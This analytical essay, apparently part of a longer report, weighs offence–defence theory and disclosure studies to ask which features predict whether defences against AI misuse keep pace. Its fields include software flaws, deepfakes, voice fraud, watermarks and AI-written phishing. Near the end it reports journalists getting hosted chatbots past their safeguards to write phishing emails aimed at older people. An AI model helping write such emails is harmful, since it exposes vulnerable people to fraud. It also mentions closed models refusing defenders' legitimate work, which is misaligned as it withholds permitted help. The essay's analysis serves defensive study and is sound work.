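Nobody can say how many attacks the head start prevented, because no developer openly released a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026 for comparison. The count of fixed flaws leaves out some of what defenders gained, because partners have not published all of theirs, but it also includes some flaws that defenders would have found with models already on sale.

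## Which features of a field predict whether defence keeps pace?

Early access to Mythos Preview gave defenders months to fix software. A similar delay before Stable Diffusion's release would have helped the victims of sexual deepfakes much less, because they had nothing to fix. Researchers were trying to explain such differences before most of today's models existed, usually in terms of the offence–defence balance, a term from military studies for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term for several things, including the incentive to attack, the damage an attack does and the effort it takes. It also questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours. A more useful question is what makes a particular defence arrive in time and work.

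### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. OpenAI had just released GPT-2 in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. OpenAI's critics also drew on software security to argue for releasing everything at once. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons about software would carry over to AI.

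Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication helps attackers most in what the two call a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Releasing weights extends this help to people who could never afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide. This avoids judging each open model only against those already available.

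Whether defence keeps pace depends on whether defenders already had the knowledge, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it. Software does well because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many programs update themselves. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

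Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse would resemble the locks. They discussed a 2019 fraud that used a cloned voice to exploit people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. They also doubted that detectors would solve the problem, since attackers can train models to evade them, and checking calls might require surveillance and raise false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

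### What happens when both sides get better tools

An open model can improve attack and defence at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when both sides invest more in finding software flaws. If each side finds flaws at random, the average number that only the attacker knows about is

A × (1 − D/N)

where N is the number of flaws in the software, A is the number the attacker finds, and D is the number the defender finds. Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker has an average of 1.6 that the defender missed. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. The number falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when each finds all ten. Better tools therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

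The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that programmers add no new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Two teams using the same open generative model could well find some of the same flaws.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which is a poor description of 2026. If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find, the formula becomes

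A × (1 − fD/N)

By November, maintainers were known to have fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. With f at one in eight, an attacker who finds all ten flaws can still use 8.75 of them on average, even if the defender has found all ten too. Whenever f is below one half, better tools for both sides keep helping the attacker and never reach the point where they start to favour the defender. The one-in-eight figure is for a single date, and companies fix their own code faster, but the turning point still depends on repairs as well as discoveries. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, similarly warns that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence.

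Garfinkel and Dafoe found a different pattern for missiles, where more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, then on average two of ten missiles get through, or 20 of 100. The ship can't solve this by filling the air with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

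Detecting fakes looks more like missile defence than like patching software. Defenders can work through the limited number of flaws in software, but catching one fake does nothing to prevent the next, and there is no limit to how many pictures someone can generate. A detector that catches 80% of fakes misses 20 out of 100 and 2,000 out of 10,000.

A more capable model does not necessarily help the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a lead in performance may disappear when a field approaches a ceiling. Voice cloning has an obvious ceiling, since a clone can at best match the speaker's real voice. Once criminals have a model close to that ceiling, a better voice generator does little for the defender.

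### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

There is more data on the disclosure of software flaws than on the release of models. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots (computers set up to attract attacks) to count attacks on 328 flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They estimated the effect of publication by comparing changes in attacks on published flaws that had no patch with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret.

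Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day on average, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. These averages are fragile. The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the flaws, and almost all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of the eight comparisons between periods. In a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time, attacks on published flaws were slightly more frequent after a patch came out.

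Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available, and 40 days when one wasn't. They took this as a sign that attackers learn from patches how to exploit a flaw. The problem was visible 20 years before GLM-5.3, which can do in hours what took those attackers weeks.

Disclosure can also put pressure on software companies. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied whether companies release patches sooner when a flaw is public, and an earlier version of the work concluded that they do. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the team's data and questioned that conclusion, but a simple plot is weaker evidence than a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the flaws.

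#### Attacks on real companies

Sam Ransbotham, who studies information systems at Boston College, used company records instead of honeypots. His 2010 study, described in LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, covered 400 million security alerts from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. Attackers tried to exploit flaws in open-source software about three days sooner than flaws in proprietary software, and the attacks reached about 50% more of their potential targets. Attacks also came sooner when defenders had a signature, a pattern that security software uses to recognise an attack. Ransbotham suspected that attackers were learning from the signatures.

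A security practitioner, dave (2010), objected on the Dailydave mailing list that one widely exploited flaw in WordPress, the website software, could have skewed the whole result. The objection is serious because a large number of alerts does not make up for a small number of important flaws. The study also compares two kinds of software that differ in many ways besides the openness of their code.

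*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), a later study, deals more directly with who should learn about a danger first. It compared flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws whose disclosure was limited. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but did not change their total number. The effect was stronger when many other flaws were coming out at the same time, which gives defenders more to deal with, as it did in October 2026.

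Paying researchers to report flaws responsibly seems to help. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, by Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, found that flaws disclosed through such schemes had a lower risk of exploitation and attracted fewer attacks over two years. An earlier version, from 2008, found that attackers were just as likely to exploit these flaws eventually, but took longer. In Ransbotham's doctoral thesis (2008), the difference appears in the first week after disclosure. Both versions support giving defenders some time, even if it does not prevent the attack altogether.

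Working exploits matter more than descriptions of flaws. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of reports on software flaws, found that attacks began an average of 98 days earlier when someone published exploit code before the patch was out. About a third of the flaws that attackers used had public exploit code, and these accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest. The code may not have caused all of that difference, because attackers and researchers probably both prefer the most useful flaws.

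These researchers all studied information about particular flaws. A published flaw usually has a patch, or will have one soon, whereas an open model can find flaws that nobody has listed. The studies are good evidence that the order of events matters, but they can't show how many attacks the release of a model will cause.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines how society can reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread. It divides the responses into avoidance, which makes misuse harder; defence, which stops a misuse from succeeding; and remedy, which limits the damage after it succeeds.

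Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive email tailored to a particular person. A company can keep its staff's contact details private, which makes the email harder to send. It can require a second employee's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, so that fooling one person is not enough. It can also keep false documents on its servers to reduce the value of whatever a thief takes.

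None of these measures requires a generator's weights or even a sample of its output. The same is true of some of the most useful measures against voice fraud, such as calling a relative back or freezing a transfer. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework fits them less well because it covers what defenders learn from a publication. But adaptation can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm.

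The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI tools built for defence, including those that find software flaws, may also speed up attacks.

### Seven features and five fields

The theories and the record suggest seven features to look for:

- One fix protects many people, so a few organisations can act for everyone.
- Defenders can cheaply check whether the defence worked, so mistakes don't use up reviewers' time.
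- The harm depends on deception, so a correct warning can prevent it.
- The signal that the defence relies on survives compression, phone lines and editing.
- Attackers have trouble testing their work against the defence.
- The people who have to adopt the defence, or pay for it, have a good reason to do so.
- Defenders need the generator's weights, because samples of its output are not enough.

The first six features should make a defence more likely to keep pace. The need for weights instead predicts whether open release will speed up the defence.

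| Feature | Deceptive images | Sexual deepfakes | Voice fraud | Watermarks | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fix protects many | Partly: a platform can run one detector for all users, but must keep updating it | No: blocking one picture does not stop the next | Partly: a bank's payment rules cover all its customers | On closed services: users of open models can leave the mark out | Yes: one patch works for everyone who installs it |
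| Cheap to check | No: the origin of a picture is often unknown | For known pictures: a program compares hashes | For requests: a phone call can confirm them | Yes, if there is a mark: its absence shows little | Usually: a computer can rerun the input that caused a crash |
| Harm depends on deception | Usually: people have to think the picture is real | No: a picture can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake | Yes: someone has to believe the caller | Varies: a mark helps only where the harm comes from deception | Mostly no: an exploit works on a program |
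| Signal survives | Poorly: resizing and compression remove traces | Fairly well: hashes can match resized copies | Poorly: phone lines remove traces | Partly: marks survive light editing but not every attack | Does not apply: a patch changes the program itself |
| Hard to test against | Only if the detector is private | No: uploaders see which pictures get through | Yes for call-backs, no for public detectors | Only if the detector is private or limits queries | No: attackers can study the patch, but it still removes the flaw |
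| Reason to adopt | Weak: platforms pay and the public benefits | Weak without a law: platforms pay and victims benefit | Strong for British banks, which reimburse most victims | Growing: laws now require marks from many providers | Mixed: companies protect their own code, but volunteers maintain much shared code |
| Weights needed | Rarely: samples give most of the benefit | No: hash matching needs only the reported picture | No: detectors need samples, and payment checks need neither | Mainly for research on marks in open models | Sometimes: weights help when a provider refuses or data must stay private |
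| Has defence kept pace? | No | No | Payment checks have done better than detectors | On some closed services | In finding flaws, but not in fixing them |

#### Where the features conflict

Voice fraud depends on deception, so a warning during the call could prevent it, but phone lines weaken the signal a detector needs. The first feature favours defence and the second hinders it, and the table gives no rule for weighing them. Banks and families can avoid this problem by checking the request, for example with a call-back, instead of judging the voice. Call-backs and voice detectors address the same fraud but differ on almost every row of the table, which suggests that the features describe particular defences better than whole fields.

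Deception also matters only for some defences. Sexual deepfakes and software exploits can both do harm without fooling anyone, yet defenders have a good remedy for software flaws because a patch removes the cause of the harm. Labelling a picture doesn't do this, so it is a poor remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe asked a better question, which is whether detecting an attack is enough to defend against it.

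With watermarks, a reliable test conflicts with weak adoption, and adoption matters more, because the test needs a mark to find.

#### Where the predictions fail

In 2026, fixes for software flaws fell far behind reports, although software should be the success in the table. One patch can protect everyone, a computer can check most findings, and Shevlane and Dafoe considered knowledge about software flaws comparatively good for defence. The scheme would fit if it gave more weight to the people who have to write and install patches, but that explanation would be written to match the result.

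Grok is another case that doesn't fit neatly. Central control should have let the company fix the problem quickly and completely, but its restrictions did not fully work. Fixing a problem also depends on the company wanting to fix it and doing so correctly.

The prediction about testing is harder to judge. The attacks that defeated most image detectors took place in a laboratory, and criminals may not bother with such attacks if most of their targets never use a detector.

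#### What the theories missed

Shevlane and Dafoe expected the defenders in some cases to be large technology companies, which could make the relevant discoveries themselves. They did not discuss a case like Hugging Face's, in which closed models refused to help the defenders. In such a case, publishing weights can matter even if the same ability already exists elsewhere, because defenders may not be allowed to use it.

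Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, so it leaves out how each side learns from the other's moves, as attackers do from a patch or a signature. It also omits the people who read reports and approve fixes.

A few fields examined after the fact can't establish a general rule. Six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, and five fields can cover at most five of them, so many other rules would fit the same results. The fields also aren't independent, since the same image models produce political fakes, sexual deepfakes and the pictures that people try to watermark. Knowing the results also made it easier to choose the features. A fairer test is to apply the features to a field that wasn't used to choose them.

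### A test on AI-written phishing

Phishing emails trick people into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or sending money. Garfinkel and Dafoe named phishing as a subject for future work but did not model it. The seven features lead to these predictions:

| Feature | Prediction for AI-written phishing |
|---|---|
| One fix protects many | Filters run by email providers will help more than training each employee |
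| Cheap to check | Checking the sender or the request will work better than judging who wrote the text |
| Harm depends on deception | Warnings will help if they come before the person acts |
| Signal survives | Suspicious links and sending patterns will outlast clues in the wording, which a model can rewrite |
| Hard to test against | Criminals will get past some filters, because they can open accounts and send themselves test emails |
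| Reason to adopt | Providers will keep improving filters, because customers can leave, while busy employees will ignore training |
| Weights needed | Open release will do little for defenders, who already receive huge numbers of real phishing emails |

The prediction about training has the best support. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months, and gave some employees training when they fell for one. The failure rate of trained employees was only 1.7% lower than that of the others. The experiment did not specifically test AI-written emails, but better-written emails are unlikely to make the training more effective.

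Some evidence also supports relying on signals other than the wording. In September 2025, Microsoft described a phishing campaign in which attackers had probably used a language model to write code that disguised a harmful attachment. Microsoft's filters blocked the emails anyway, partly because of how the attackers had addressed them, the type of file attached and the website it led to. This is one small campaign, described by the company that sells the filter, and Microsoft reported little about the emails its filters missed.

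Attackers don't seem to need open weights for phishing. In September 2025, Reuters reported that its journalists had persuaded several popular hosted chatbots to help write phishing emails aimed at older people, so the chatbots' safeguards were not much of an obstacle. The journalists sent a selection of the emails to 108 volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI made the emails more convincing.

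The FBI's loss figures for business email compromise are less informative, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an email. The Oregon city's recovery of its money fits the prediction about checking requests instead of text, because the warning was about the receiving account.

The evidence therefore fits the predictions about training and filters, but one could reasonably have guessed both without a list of features. The more important prediction, that open release does little to help defenders against phishing, has not been tested. An email provider could test it by counting the phishing emails that reached its customers before and after a major open release, and recording which improvements to its filters had used the new model.
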